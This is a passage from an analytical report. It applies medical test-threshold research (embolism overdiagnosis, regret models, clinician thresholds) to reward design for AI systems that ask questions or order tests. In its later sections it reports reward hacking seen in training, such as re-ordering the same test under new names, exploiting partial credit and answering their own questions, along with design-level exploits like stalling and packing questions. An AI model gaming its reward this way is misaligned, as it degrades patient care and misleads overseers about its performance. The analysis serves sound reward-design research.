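This evidence is indirect. Hospitals may have recorded clots more thoroughly in later years, and some of the extra diagnoses were probably false alarms. Treatment may also have prevented nonfatal harm. But the pattern recurred in Western Australia. *Computed Tomography Angiography for Detection of Pulmonary Embolism in Western Australia* reports that use of the scan rose fivefold there between 2003 and 2015 and hospital admissions for embolism rose by more than a third, while mortality stayed about the same. Doctors have also become much more willing to investigate a possible embolism. *How to Combat Over-Testing for Patients Suspected of Pulmonary Embolism*,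 a review, reports that the share of investigated patients who had an embolism fell from about 25 percent in the 2000s to around 5 percent in the latest trials.

The threshold formula leaves out overdiagnosis because it counts the full benefit, B, for every case the test finds. Suppose that half the cases in the running example are harmless. Treating a harmless case loses 1 instead of gaining 9, so the average benefit of treating a case falls to 4, and the testing threshold rises from 3.6 to 7.9 percent even if the cost of the test stays at 0.1. A more sensitive test tends to find milder cases, so B can fall as the test appears to improve. This also casts some doubt on the gain that Abaluck and colleagues expected from scanning different patients, because most of that gain came from finding more clots.

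### Whether a normal result reassures the patient

Doctors often try to reassure patients by ordering tests they expect to be normal. If this worked, the formula would be leaving out a benefit. *Reassurance after diagnostic testing with a low pretest probability of serious disease* (Rolfe and Burton, 2013) combined 14 randomized trials with 3,828 patients whose symptoms were unlikely to mean anything serious. Testing had no overall effect on worry about illness, general anxiety or whether the symptoms lasted.

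The finding about symptoms is fairly reliable because ten trials measured them. Only three trials measured worry, and their combined result is compatible with anything from a large reduction to a moderate increase. Eight of the 14 trials concerned indigestion, so the results may not hold for a man who thinks he is having a heart attack.

Patients who had tests did visit the doctor slightly less often afterwards. The Los Angeles Times' *In many patients, diagnostic testing isn’t reassuring after all* (2013) reports that doctors would have to test 16 to 26 patients to prevent one visit. Kurt Kroenke, who wrote a commentary on the review, estimated that this would cost $4,000 to $16,000. Explaining the condition to patients may work as well for less money. The Incidental Economist describes research on low back pain in which practitioners trained to explain the condition prevented one later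 visit for every 17 patients. The comparison is loose because the patients had different complaints, but it matters for a chatbot, which can explain a condition at almost no cost but can't run a scan.

Other benefits missing from the formula are easier to defend. Boyles, Lynen and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*, discuss a form of tuberculosis that infects the lining of the brain and kills nearly everyone who goes untreated. Doctors often have to start treatment before they are sure. A positive test then doesn't change the decision to treat, so the formula gives it no value. But it can let doctors stop antibiotics meant for another possible diagnosis and avoid searching for other causes, and it can persuade the patient to complete a long and unpleasant treatment. A negative result can prompt doctors to look for another cause. Pauker and Kassirer's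 model covers only one disease and one treatment, so it undervalues tests when several diseases are possible.

### What the doctor stands to gain or lose

Doctors can give too little weight to the cost of a test because they profit from testing or because they don't know the full cost. If a test costs the patient 0.5 and earns the doctor the equivalent of 0.4, then by Mullainathan and Obermeyer's formula the doctor will act as if it cost 0.1. A doctor who earns nothing from testing but puts the cost at 0.1 because they overlooked the follow-on care will make the same choices, but better information would help only this second doctor.

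There is less direct evidence on payment than one might expect. Kroenke suggested that doctors would find it hard to cut back on tests partly because insurers pay relatively well for them. In the cataract study, the odds of further heart care were 26 percent higher when a cardiac specialist performed the ECG than when a primary care doctor did. Fees could explain the difference, but so could specialists' training or sicker patients. In Abaluck and colleagues' study, doctors overused lung scans even though they weren't paid for ordering them.

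Fear of lawsuits instead makes a missed disease worse for the doctor. In Ganguli and colleagues' survey, 31 percent of the internists who had followed up their latest incidental finding cited concern about being sued as a reason. More cited the finding's apparent importance (59 percent) or local custom (44 percent). Asked what would limit the harm from such follow-up, 42 percent chose malpractice reform and 16 percent chose paying doctors for value.

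Suppose that the threat of a lawsuit doubles B in the doctor's mind from 9 to 18. With the test cost at 0.1, the range for testing moves from 3.6–41.2 percent to 1.8–26.9 percent. The doctor now tests people at lower risk and treats more people without testing them. Paying the doctor to test would instead widen the range at both ends. Likewise, an AI system would test more low-risk patients if its reward had either a larger penalty for missed disease or a lower test cost. But the larger penalty would make it test fewer higher-risk patients, while the lower test cost would make it test more.

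### Regret over a missed disease

A doctor can dread missing a disease without any thought of a court. Some researchers have therefore replaced measured benefits and harms with regret. Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues (2015), in *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making*, distinguish regret of omission, over failing to treat someone who needed it, from regret of commission, over giving a harmful treatment to someone who did not. If R is the regret of omission and C the regret of commission, the regret threshold for treatment is

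p = 1/(1 + R/C)

This is the usual threshold formula with regret in place of outcomes. A doctor who would regret a missed clot three times as much as a needless prescription has a treatment threshold of 25 percent, regardless of the drug's trial results.

Most doctors presumably use both evidence and feeling. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2012), in *Dual processing model of medical decision-making*, combine them by drawing on the psychological theory that people think in two ways, one fast and intuitive and the other slow and analytical. The analytical part multiplies each outcome by its probability. The intuitive part recognizes only that an outcome is possible, so it gives disease and no disease equal weight. If γ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on intuition, the threshold becomes

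p = H/(B + H) × [1 + γ/(2(1 − γ)) × (C − R)/H]

With B = 9 and H = 1, the threshold is 10 percent when γ is zero. When γ is one half, the threshold drops to 5 percent if the doctor's regret of omission is 2 and regret of commission is 1. If the doctor has recently seen a patient bleed badly from the treatment, so that regret of omission is 1 and regret of commission is 3, the threshold rises to 20 percent. The formula can describe both overtreatment and undertreatment, though Djulbegovic and colleagues caution against taking it as an exact account of how anyone thinks.

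Tsalatsanis and colleagues extended the model to testing and found that a doctor who relies entirely on intuition should never order a test. A test is meant to change a probability, and this doctor ignores probabilities.

*How do physicians decide to treat* (Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues, 2014) compared the three models with the choices of 41 participants, 39 of them practising physicians. Each participant read six invented cases, three of possible pulmonary embolism and three of possible relapse in acute myeloid leukaemia. The balance of benefit and harm varied between the cases, and participants rated how much they would regret each kind of mistake. The instructions told them the probability above which treatment was justified in the basic version of each case.

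| Case | Chose to treat: embolism | Chose to treat: leukaemia |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit high relative to harm | 41 of 41 | 36 of 41 |
| Basic version | 40 of 41 | 27 of 41 |
| Benefit low relative to harm | 16 of 41 | 8 of 41 |

The participants treated less as the benefit shrank, as any threshold model predicts. Over all 246 decisions, the standard model, which maximizes expected utility, matched 168, the regret model 187 and the dual-process model 208. The advantage of regret over expected utility was borderline (an odds ratio of 1.49, p = 0.056). The dual-process model did clearly better than both. (The paper's odds ratios for it, 1.75 against expected utility and 2.61 against regret, appear to have changed places, since each falls where the other belongs in the confidence intervals and the counts.)

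The comparison was uneven. In every case, the number of decisions the standard model got right equals the number of participants who chose treatment, so it must have predicted treatment every time. It used the same published benefits and harms for everybody, while the other models used each participant's own ratings. Those ratings should help a model fit participants' choices better, whether or not regret drives those choices.

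A good fit also doesn't mean that regret belongs in the cost of testing. A patient's regret is part of the patient's outcome, whereas a doctor's regret is more like a fee, a private interest that may lead the doctor away from what the patient would want.

### Thresholds read from doctors' choices

Researchers can infer a threshold from doctors' decisions instead of calculating it. Cai, Ebell and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of a rapid home test on telehealth decision-making for influenza*, gave 202 American clinicians short descriptions of a 35-year-old woman consulting them remotely with flu-like symptoms. The clinicians estimated her chance of having influenza, then chose whether to recommend care at home, ask her to come in for an examination, or start treatment over the phone. From 570 decisions, Cai and colleagues estimated a testing threshold of 23.7 percent, the probability at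 which half of the clinicians would stop ruling influenza out, and a treatment threshold of 62.8 percent, the probability at which half would treat without seeing her.

Fifty-six percent of the clinicians' estimates were too high compared with a published risk score. Cai and colleagues then told them the score's probability, updated with the result of a home flu test, and asked again. The thresholds hardly changed (to 26.3 and 59.4 percent), but requests for an office visit fell from 41 to 20 percent of cases. The clinicians seem to have had fairly stable thresholds and poor estimates. The design can't separate the effect of the home test from the effect of learning a more accurate probability.

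Thresholds varied much more between countries. In *A novel approach to the determination of clinical decision thresholds*, Ebell, Locatelli and Senn (2015) used a similar method with 200 American and Swiss clinicians.

| Condition | Threshold | US | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza | Testing | 4.5% | 32% |
| Influenza | Treatment | 55% | 68% |
| Acute coronary syndrome | Testing | 3.8% | 0.7% |
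| Acute coronary syndrome | Treatment | 76% | 58% |

American and Swiss doctors differed by more than chance would explain only in testing for influenza and in treating acute coronary syndrome. Still, they would disagree about whether to test a patient with a 20 percent chance of influenza. Ebell and colleagues suggest that differences between the health systems may explain this. Both groups would test over a wider range of probabilities for acute coronary syndrome than for influenza, which makes sense because a wrong decision about the heart does more harm.

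The American testing threshold for influenza was 4.5 percent in the 2015 study and 23.7 percent in the 2022 study. One likely reason is that "testing" meant a rapid test in 2015 and a trip to the office in 2022, and a more burdensome test should raise the testing threshold. But it should also lower the treatment threshold, which was higher in 2022 (62.8 percent) than in 2015 (55 percent), so the added burden can't be the whole explanation.

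Someone setting a price can use these figures as a record of what doctors now accept. A chatbot that called in everyone with a 2 percent chance of influenza would be using a far lower threshold than doctors in either country, and its developer should have to explain why. Inferring the costs behind the thresholds is much harder, because the result depends on how accurately an office visit detects influenza. If a visit is as accurate as the test in the running example, the 2022 thresholds imply that treatment helps the sick 1.6 times as much as it harms the well. If it is only as accurate as the home test, with a sensitivity of 70 percent and a specificity of 95 percent, the ratio falls to 1.1.

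Any ratio obtained this way also reflects the fees, fears and regrets of the doctors who took part. Boyles and colleagues cite a study that inferred a treatment threshold of 0 percent for very unstable patients with HIV and possible tuberculous meningitis. That threshold is understandable at the bedside, but using it in a formula would mean treating every such patient, however unlikely the disease.

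### Faults in the formula itself

Some problems come from applying the formula to decisions it doesn't fit. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) examines patients who have taken a blood thinner for six to twelve months after a blood clot and must decide whether to continue. In a trial of rivaroxaban, 7.1 percent of patients on placebo had another clot, compared with 1.3 percent on the drug, a reduction of about 81 percent. But the drug caused major bleeding in 4.8 percent of patients.

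If a clot and a bleed are equally bad, the benefit of treating is 81 percent of 7.1 percent, or 5.8 percent, and the classic method gives a threshold of 4.8/5.8, or 83 percent. A doctor who took "the disease" to mean another clot would compare this with the patient's 7.1 percent risk and stop the drug. That would count the 7.1 percent twice, because the threshold already includes it in the benefit. These patients certainly have the underlying condition, so the decision depends on their risk of another clot. Treatment is worthwhile if that risk exceeds 4.8 percent divided by 0.81, or 5.9 percent, and the average patient in the trial was above that level.

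That threshold is still calculated as if a clot and a bleed were equally bad, and many patients disagree. Djulbegovic and colleagues cite research in which patients typically regarded a bleed as three-quarters as bad as a clot, which lowers the threshold to 4.4 percent. Some would have accepted 22 bleeds to avoid one clot, which lowers it to 0.3 percent. Yet guideline panels routinely recommend thresholds without showing how they calculated them or which patient values they assumed.

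Doctors rarely use the model at the bedside, even though researchers published charts to make it easier to use more than two decades before the 2018 paper. Boyles and colleagues add that there is no agreement on how best to set a treatment threshold. Value-of-information analyses of research have the same weakness, because they take their costs and benefits from models like this one. An analysis that counted every detected lung clot as a benefit would give a funder little reason to pay for a trial of leaving the smallest clots untreated.

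### Whether a flawed threshold is better than none

The model's defenders accept many of these faults and still want doctors to use it. Doctors who never state a threshold still use one, because every decision to treat or wait implies that the probability was high enough or too low. Djulbegovic and colleagues argue in the 2018 paper that such unstated thresholds probably explain some of the wide variation in medical practice, and that the model agrees well with treatment guidelines once it includes patients' values. That agreement looks loose, because their thresholds range from 0.3 to 5.9 percent over six to twelve months, while the guidelines they cite classify risks of 3, 15 and 30 percent over five years as low, intermediate and high.

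Boyles and colleagues make a more practical case for explicit thresholds. Suppose doctors should treat tuberculous meningitis whenever its probability is above 2 percent, and a negative test cuts the odds to a tenth. Then a patient whose probability was above about 17 percent before the test should be treated even if the result is negative. (Their paper gives 20 percent, read from a chart.) A doctor without an explicit threshold may be falsely reassured by the negative result and withhold a drug the patient needs. An explicit threshold is also easy to recalculate when a better test becomes available. Boyles and colleagues still want randomized trials of any strategy built on the model before doctors adopt it.

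The defenders seem to be right about doctors. Colleagues and patients can dispute a written threshold, and a doctor can overrule it when it leads to an absurd decision. The argument is weaker for an AI reward, because a cost left out of the reward doesn't influence training unless somebody notices the results and changes the rule.

Each omission has a plausible counterpart in an AI reward. Most of the matches below are inferences from the medical evidence.

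| Missing or wrong in the medical formula | Counterpart in an AI reward | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Care that a test sets off | A price per test that ignores what the result leads to | Partly documented: ACTMED's experiments gave every test the same cost |
| Harmless disease | Full points for a correct diagnosis that does the patient no good | Inference |
| Reassurance that may not happen | Higher ratings for answers that recommend a test | Inference |
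| The doctor's fees and fear of lawsuits | The developer's wish to keep users and avoid blame | Inference |
| Regret over a missed disease | Extra penalties for the errors that upset raters most | Inference |
| Patients' own values | One error penalty for every user and every mistake | Documented: Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme ignores the size of errors |
| A risk counted twice | A higher confidence threshold for risky cases, plus a separate penalty for the same harm | Inference |

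## Reward designs that charge for inquiry and give it credit

To train a system that asks good questions, a developer has to decide how many points a question is worth. Some reward designs subtract points for every question, test or search. Others add points for the information gained, and many do both. Nearly all of them also reward some behaviour that their designers didn't want.

### Charging by the step

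The simplest charge is a fixed cost. If a correct answer earns S points and each question costs c, the score is

S (if the answer is correct) − c × number of questions

Another question is worth asking if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than c/S, where c is the charge for the question and S is the reward for a correct answer. In *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026) trained models to play Twenty Questions with a charge of this kind. A correct guess earned 5 points, and any turn without one lost 1 point. If the game had allowed only one guess, another question would have been worth asking only if it raised the chance of a correct guess by more than 20 percentage points.

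With a fixed charge for asking a question, the gain in accuracy needed to justify asking shrinks as the penalty for a wrong answer grows. If a wrong answer loses λ points, each percentage point of accuracy is worth 1 + λ times as much as it is without the penalty. With a charge of 0.1, a system that has to answer either way should ask a question that improves its chances by at least 10 percentage points when λ = 0, or at least one percentage point when λ = 9.

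A model can avoid most of a per-step penalty by packing ten questions into one message. The patient still has to answer all ten, but the penalty applies only once. A penalty can also eliminate questions altogether, because a partly trained model that can't yet use the replies gains nothing from asking. It may stop asking before it learns to ask well, much as Granite stopped answering when abstaining earned a reward.

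### Charging by the bill

A developer could instead subtract the price of each test from the model's score. If a correct diagnosis is worth V dollars, the score is V for a correct diagnosis minus the total price of the tests. Hsu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MedAction*, trained a model to diagnose patients by ordering up to one test per turn, then priced its tests at US Medicare rates. They did not charge the model for the tests, but their figures for 100 difficult cases show what effect a charge would have.

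| Model | Average turns | Test cost per case | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B before training | 3.02 | $841 | 46% |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 4.12 | $1,162 | 62% |
| Qwen3.5-27B after training | 4.14 | $1,011 | 70% |

Training raised the cost per case by $170 and produced 24 more correct diagnoses per 100 cases, so under a money charge the trained model would score higher if V were above about $710. Its first four tests cost between $264 and $287 each. If V were $5,000, each test would have to raise the chance of a correct diagnosis by between five and six percentage points to justify its cost.

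A charge based only on the price of tests omits other burdens, such as discomfort, delay and the care that follows an unneeded ECG. A model could also reduce its charge by referring the patient to a specialist who orders the same scan, unless the reward counts the specialist's tests too.

### Discounting late answers

A discount multiplies the reward by a factor γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, for each step before the answer. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) applied one to a model, Qwen3-8B, that could retrieve documents once before answering a factual question or answer from memory. A correct answer earned 1 without retrieval and γ with it, and a wrong answer earned nothing.

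Let p_da be the chance that a direct answer is right, and p_ret the chance that an answer is right after retrieval. Answering directly is worth p_da on average, and retrieving first is worth γ × p_ret. Retrieval therefore pays when

γ × p_ret ≥ p_da

If a model has a 58 percent chance of answering correctly with retrieval and a 5 percent chance without it, retrieval raises its expected reward at any γ above 0.09. If its chance without retrieval is already 50 percent, γ must be above 0.86.

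Ding and colleagues tested the model on 1,000 questions from PopQA, drawing γ at random between 0.1 and 0.65 for each one.

| Policy | Retrieved | Correct | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 0% | 22.6% | 0.226 |
| Always retrieve | 100% | 57.8% | 0.213 |
| Model decides without reasoning | 97.7% | 61.9% | 0.244 |
| Model decides after reasoning | 61.4% | 50.1% | 0.283 |
| Model decides after reasoning, given its chance of being right | 65.3% | 51.2% | 0.293 |

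Always retrieving more than doubled accuracy but scored slightly less than never retrieving, because the discounts were so steep.

Unlike a fixed charge, a discount takes a share of the reward for a right answer, so it takes little when the answer will probably be wrong. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, one more search lowers the expected reward by 0.09 points if the final answer has a 90 percent chance of being right, but by only 0.01 if it has a 10 percent chance. A model can therefore keep searching, or keep questioning a patient, with almost no penalty on the cases it will probably get wrong.

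A discount also doesn't account for how much a right answer is worth. Multiplying the reward by ten multiplies both sides of the retrieval rule by ten, so the model retrieves as often for a question about a heart attack as for one about a film.

Adding an error penalty to a discounted reward can encourage stalling. Suppose a triage system must choose an answer and has a 60 percent chance of being right. It gains 1 point if it is right and loses 4 if it is wrong, so answering now is worth 0.6 − 1.6, or −1.0. If each question multiplies later gains and losses by γ = 0.9, asking a useless question first raises this to −0.9. The developer can prevent this by discounting only the reward for right answers, or by subtracting a fixed number of points for each question.

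### Why a price needs a probability beside it

A model needs an accurate estimate of its chance of being right to apply the retrieval rule. On PopQA, Qwen3-8B's stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by 62 percentage points on average. Ding and colleagues used questions with known answers to correct the stated confidence, which cut the gap to about 3 points. They then put the corrected probability in the model's prompt.

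They did this because they doubted that reinforcement learning would correct the model's confidence. They argue that a model trained for a long time on factual questions is more likely to memorize the facts than to learn how often it is wrong. The benefit on PopQA was only 0.01 points per question, which could be due to chance, but results on a coding task give stronger support.

In that task, the model had to read a data file without knowing its format. It could test one feature of the format or run its code to see if it worked, and each action discounted the final reward. Reinforcement learning raised the average reward from 0.229 to 0.259. But the trained model always ran a test before trying its code, even when running the code would have reduced the reward less. Ding and colleagues then trained a small separate model to predict the format from the file's name, and gave its probabilities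 to the main model during training. The average reward rose to 0.268, and the main model began to try its code first when doing so reduced the reward only slightly.

Results from a simpler game suggest that reasoning matters as well. One of three boxes holds a prize, and the player can either check a box, which reduces the reward, or commit to one. Given the probabilities in its prompt, Qwen3-8B followed the best policy in 94 percent of games when it reasoned before acting and in 20 percent when it did not. If Moon's models replied without working through the calculation, this may help explain why they ignored the probabilities they were given.

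### Paying for facts

A charge discourages poor questions but gives a model little help in finding good ones. Many developers therefore add a bonus for information.

Verma, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Medical Conversational AI through Online Reinforcement Learning with Information-Theoretic Rewards*, present a method called IGFT for training models to take a patient's history. Each simulated patient has a written history containing about 10 to 15 clinical facts, such as a symptom or when it began. For every fact that has not yet come out, the program estimates the probability p that the model's question will reveal it. The bonus is the sum, over these facts, of

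1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

H(p) is the uncertainty, in bits, about whether the fact will be revealed. The method also weights facts by category and adds a quality score from GPT-4o-mini based on criteria such as clinical relevance.

IGFT improved the histories that models wrote after their interviews. On 48 test cases, the F1 score, which combines a history's accuracy and completeness, rose from 0.368 to 0.408 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and from 0.367 to 0.384 for Llama-3.1-8B. These scores don't measure whether the extra facts would have improved diagnosis.

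The printed formula has a serious flaw because it rewards a predictable outcome even when the question is unlikely to reveal anything. A question earns 0.71 bits for a fact whether its chance of revealing that fact is 95 percent or 5 percent, and nothing if the chance is even. If ten facts remain, asking the man with the tight chest about his favourite colour would earn about 7 bits, since it would almost certainly reveal none of them. Only the quality score discourages such questions, and it may account for much of the improvement. A bonus equal to the expected number of new facts, the sum of p over the facts, would avoid the problem.

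### Paying for a shorter list of possibilities

Experimental-design rewards score a question by its information gain, which is how much it is expected to reduce uncertainty about what the model is trying to identify. In Twenty Questions, suppose 20 equally likely animals remain. A question that splits them into two groups of ten earns one bit, while a guess at a single animal earns only 0.29 bits because the answer will probably be no, which rules out just one animal.

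Hartmann and colleagues combined this bonus with their charges for questions. Their method, ASIG, has the model list possible targets and estimate the answer for each. The reward at each turn is the current question's information gain plus a weighted average of the game points from that turn and the next two. The current question's 1-point charge has a weight of about 0.37 in that average, while a perfect yes/no question earns a full point for information, so the bonus for such a question is nearly three times the weighted charge.

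At first the models rarely made specific guesses, so Hartmann and colleagues trained them on the game's points alone for the first 20 of the 40 rounds, then added the information bonus. ASIG more than doubled the success rate of a 7-billion-parameter model, but raised that of a 14-billion-parameter model by only 4.2 percentage points on animals and 1.8 on plants.

The benefits carried over only weakly to MediQ, a benchmark in which a model questions a simulated patient before answering a medical question. The smaller model's accuracy rose from 46.7 to 47.6 percent, and its rate of overconfident wrong answers fell from 36.1 to 33.4 percent. The larger model's accuracy barely changed, and its rate of overconfident wrong answers rose from 20.7 to 22.2 percent.

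One weakness of ASIG is that the model being trained supplies the probabilities that determine its own reward. In *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs*, Kriz, Berthon and colleagues (2026) instead used a fixed list of 200 animals and had GPT-5 estimate the answer to each question for each animal. They also trained the model to reason before asking. Their method, AR-BED, did better than ASIG on three of four categories and about equally well on the fourth, but the comparison left out ASIG's points for correct guesses.

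They then trained a model on a medical version of the game and tested it on MediQ. The model asked five questions per case, and GPT-5 chose the diagnosis from the replies. Accuracy rose from 90.5 to 94.7 percent on skin diseases and from 84.8 to 90.2 percent in other specialties. These gains amount to four more correct diagnoses out of 95 cases and five more out of 92, so chance could explain them. Because the number of questions was fixed, the test also doesn't show when the model would stop asking.

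A fixed list can give useful questions little or no credit. When Kriz and colleagues trained a model on a list containing only mammals, "Is it a mammal?" received almost no reward, although the players' prompt said only that the target was an animal. The trained model did worse than the untrained one on animals that weren't mammals. Similarly, a medical list that left out a torn aorta would give no credit for a question useful only for detecting one.

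### Paying for a likelier right answer

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, measure a question by how much the reply helps a model predict the correct answer. Their method, CIGAsk, gives each clarifying question a score of

log P(correct answer, with the reply) − log P(correct answer, without the reply)

A frozen copy of the model computes both probabilities, and the training program multiplies the log gain in probability by 0.3 to get the bonus. If a reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 20 to 80 percent, the log gain is 1.39 and the bonus is 0.42.

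This bonus can't teach a model to ask if the model never asks. CIGAsk therefore adds 0.3 points when the model asks about an ambiguous question, and subtracts 0.3 when it fails to ask about an ambiguous one or asks about a clear one. Answering a clear question directly earns only the points for the answer.

The main test used PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables and text. In one example, a user asked for an operating loss carryforward without specifying the year, and the table had figures for both 2018 and 2019. An untrained model asked for "more context", got no useful information and gave a wrong total. The CIGAsk model asked which period the user meant and gave the right figure.

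| Training reward | Answer score (F1) | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer score only | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| With information bonus | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| With ask/don't-ask bonus | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| With both | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |

The top row is evidence against relying on the final answer alone, because the model asked about fewer than one in ten ambiguous cases even when there was no penalty for questions.

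The answer score doesn't show how often the model in the bottom row asks for clarification it doesn't need. About 16 percent of PACIFIC's questions are ambiguous. At that rate, in every 1,000 questions the model would ask for clarification on about 140 of the 160 ambiguous ones and 218 of the 840 clear ones, so most of its requests would be needless. The problem isn't inherent in the method, because a version built on Gemma-2-9B asked for clarification on 81.3 percent of ambiguous questions and only 3.1 percent of clear ones.

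Some models also learned to write a question and then answer it themselves. Others restated the user's question instead of asking their own. Removing the ask/don't-ask bonus roughly doubled the rate of these failures.

The bonus also depends on the simulated user. Li and colleagues told theirs to reveal only one detail at a time and to push back on vague requests, which should also discourage packed questions. When they replaced GPT-4o with a 3-billion-parameter model as the user, the answer score fell to 0.677. In a check of eight cases, this model's reply matched the user's intended meaning only once. A 7-billion-parameter model got all eight right, and using it as the user produced a model almost as good as the original.

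### Information that changes no decision

All of these bonuses can reward learning facts that make no difference to what anyone does. Suppose the man with the tight chest has a 3 percent chance of acute coronary syndrome, with the rest split evenly between a strained muscle and an inflamed rib joint. A question that perfectly separated the muscle from the joint would earn 0.97 bits, while one that settled whether he had the syndrome would earn 0.19. If the advice for the muscle and the joint is the same, the first question earns five times as much even though its answer wouldn't change the advice.

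CIGAsk avoids part of this problem because it starts from the correct answer, but its logarithm measures proportional change. A reply that raises the probability of the correct answer from 1 to 4 percent earns the same bonus as one that raises it from 20 to 80 percent, while one that raises it from 80 to 99 percent earns less than a sixth as much. With an error penalty of 9, a system should answer only above 90 percent. Of these three replies, only the one that reaches 99 percent makes it safe to answer, yet it earns the smallest bonus.

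A bonus based on the value of information would avoid both problems, but the developer would have to put a value on each outcome.

### Crediting tests that help the diagnosis

Medical case reports list the tests that doctors ordered, so an obvious reward is the overlap between the model's tests and the recorded ones. The usual measure, Jaccard overlap, divides the number of tests on both lists by the number on at least one. If a report lists five tests, a model that orders only two of them scores 0.4 and a model that orders all five scores 1, even if those two tests were enough to settle the diagnosis.

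Hsu and colleagues object that a case report isn't a list of the tests a patient needed. It may include redundant tests, or tests for managing the disease after diagnosis, and it omits reasonable tests that the doctors didn't order or the report didn't mention. Their alternative gives a recorded test credit only if the model's leading diagnosis doesn't move further from the truth after the result. They measure distance by counting links in PrimeKG, a database that connects related diseases. The test reward is

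recorded tests that did not set the diagnosis back / all tests that were ordered or recorded

The program caps this reward at 0.4 points, while a correct final diagnosis earns 1 point. With five recorded tests, two good ones are enough to reach the cap, so further tests earn nothing unless they improve the diagnosis.

| Test reward | Correct, MedR-Bench | Correct, harder cases | Tests followed by a worse diagnosis |
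|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 64% | – |
| Overlap with recorded tests | 75% | 73% | 15.2% |
| Overlap, minus tests that set the diagnosis back | 77% | 73% | 4.6% |

The new reward made little difference to accuracy but cut the share of tests followed by a worse diagnosis by more than two-thirds. Hsu and colleagues interpret this as better behaviour on the way to a diagnosis. But the share of tests followed by a better diagnosis hardly changed, at 34.7 percent with plain overlap and 35.1 percent with the new reward, while the share that made no difference rose from about 50 to 60 percent. The model may have learned to change its diagnosis less often rather than to choose better tests, since a model that never changes its diagnosis gets credit for every recorded test it orders.

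Hsu and colleagues chose this rule because requiring each test to improve the diagnosis would penalize a model that was right from the start, and could encourage it to keep switching diagnoses to earn more credit. But their rule can withhold credit from a good test if the model misreads the result.

During training, the model sometimes ordered the same test again under a different name. Hsu and colleagues added a penalty for this and used another language model to judge whether two orders were equivalent. They also tried giving partial credit for tests and diagnoses that resembled the correct ones. The model exploited this by ordering tests with similar names but different diagnostic uses, and by settling on wrong diagnoses in the right organ system. Without a small bonus for variety, it tended to order the same common tests for every patient.

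### Teaching a system when to stop

A model also has to stop asking questions once it has enough information. In *CaRT*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025) train models to do this with pairs of nearly identical conversations. They started with simulated doctor-patient interviews and had a separate model attempt the diagnosis after every reply. They looked for a reply that raised its success rate by at least 50 percentage points and labelled that point "stop". Then they replaced the last question and reply with others that left the success rate below 30 percent, and labelled the altered conversation "continue".

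Both conversations in a pair have the same number of turns, so a model can't use length to tell them apart. This matters because a model trained on ordinary examples became more likely to stop as a conversation went on, whatever the patient had said, whereas one trained on the pairs became more likely to stop when a reply made the diagnosis much easier.

CaRT also adds a written explanation to each example. On 102 test conversations, the original model made the right choice 56.7 percent of the time. Training on pairs alone raised this to 84.9 percent, but adding explanations lowered it to 66.3 percent. Liu and colleagues still prefer the full method because its decisions were steadier as conversations progressed and because they found signs that what it learned would generalize better. In full conversations of the same average length, the full method led to more correct diagnoses than stopping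 after a fixed number of questions.

One version added reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct choice and −1 for a wrong one. Stopping counted as correct if the diagnosing model's success rate was at least 50 percent; otherwise, continuing did. Conversations tended to get longer, and the reward included no penalty for length to prevent this. The 50 percent cut-off suits an error penalty of λ = 1 but is far too low for λ = 9. Under this rule, the model is also rewarded for asking more questions when none could help, although it should hand the case over at that point.

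Other clinical systems, including LA-CDM, use a separate module to estimate confidence and help decide when to stop. Liu and colleagues found that adding confidence estimates to their full method gave no significant improvement. A separate estimate could still be useful, because a hospital could raise the confidence threshold for dangerous conditions without retraining the model.

### Questions whose benefit comes later

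Developers often train models on people's judgments of which of two replies is better. Suppose a judge compares "This is probably a strained muscle, so rest it for a few days" with "Does it come on when you climb stairs?" A judge who sees only these replies will tend to prefer the first because it contains advice, even if the question would have led to much better advice one turn later, so a model trained on such judgments learns to guess instead of asking.

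One remedy is to continue the conversation with a simulated user after each reply and have the judge compare the outcomes. Li and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Zhang, Knox and Choi that relabels preferences this way, and point out that it produces only a binary signal. A question that raises the chance of a right answer from 60 to 61 percent can therefore get the same label as one that raises it to 95 percent. Subtracting a penalty for asking before comparing the outcomes would separate these cases. The simulated user must also be realistic, since a real patient may misunderstand the question or give up.

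When the whole conversation is scored together, as in standard GRPO, useless questions in a successful conversation get the same credit as every other part. CIGAsk gives its information bonus to the question that produced the information, but still applies credit for the final answer to the whole conversation. IGFT also scores each question separately, but doesn't account for what the question makes possible later.

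Kriz and colleagues tried to solve this by adding the discounted information gain from later questions to the reward for the current one. In an artificial diagnosis task, the model first had to collect context that was uninformative by itself but made a later step useful. A model rewarded over two steps learned to do this and identified diseases much better than one rewarded over a single step. The benefit was smaller in Twenty Questions, where a good question is usually informative immediately.

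*Abstain-R1* avoids simulation by immediately rewarding a reply that names what is missing. Naming it raises the reward for abstaining on an unanswerable question from 0.3 points to 1. Suppose a model's guess has a 50 percent chance of being right if the question is answerable, and earns nothing if the question is unanswerable. Because abstaining on an answerable question loses 1 point, a bare "I don't know" is better than guessing only when the question has more than an 83 percent chance of being unanswerable. If the model can always name what is missing, that threshold falls to 60 percent. This gives the model a good reason to work out what it would need to ask, but the reward doesn't depend on whether the user could supply the information or whether it would change the advice.

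### The designs side by side

An asterisk in the table marks behaviour that researchers saw in training. The other exploits follow from the designs themselves.

| Design | Needs a known answer? | Needs a simulated user? | Sensitive to stakes? | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost per step | Yes | Yes, for questions to people | Yes, if the error penalties reflect them | Pack several questions into one step |
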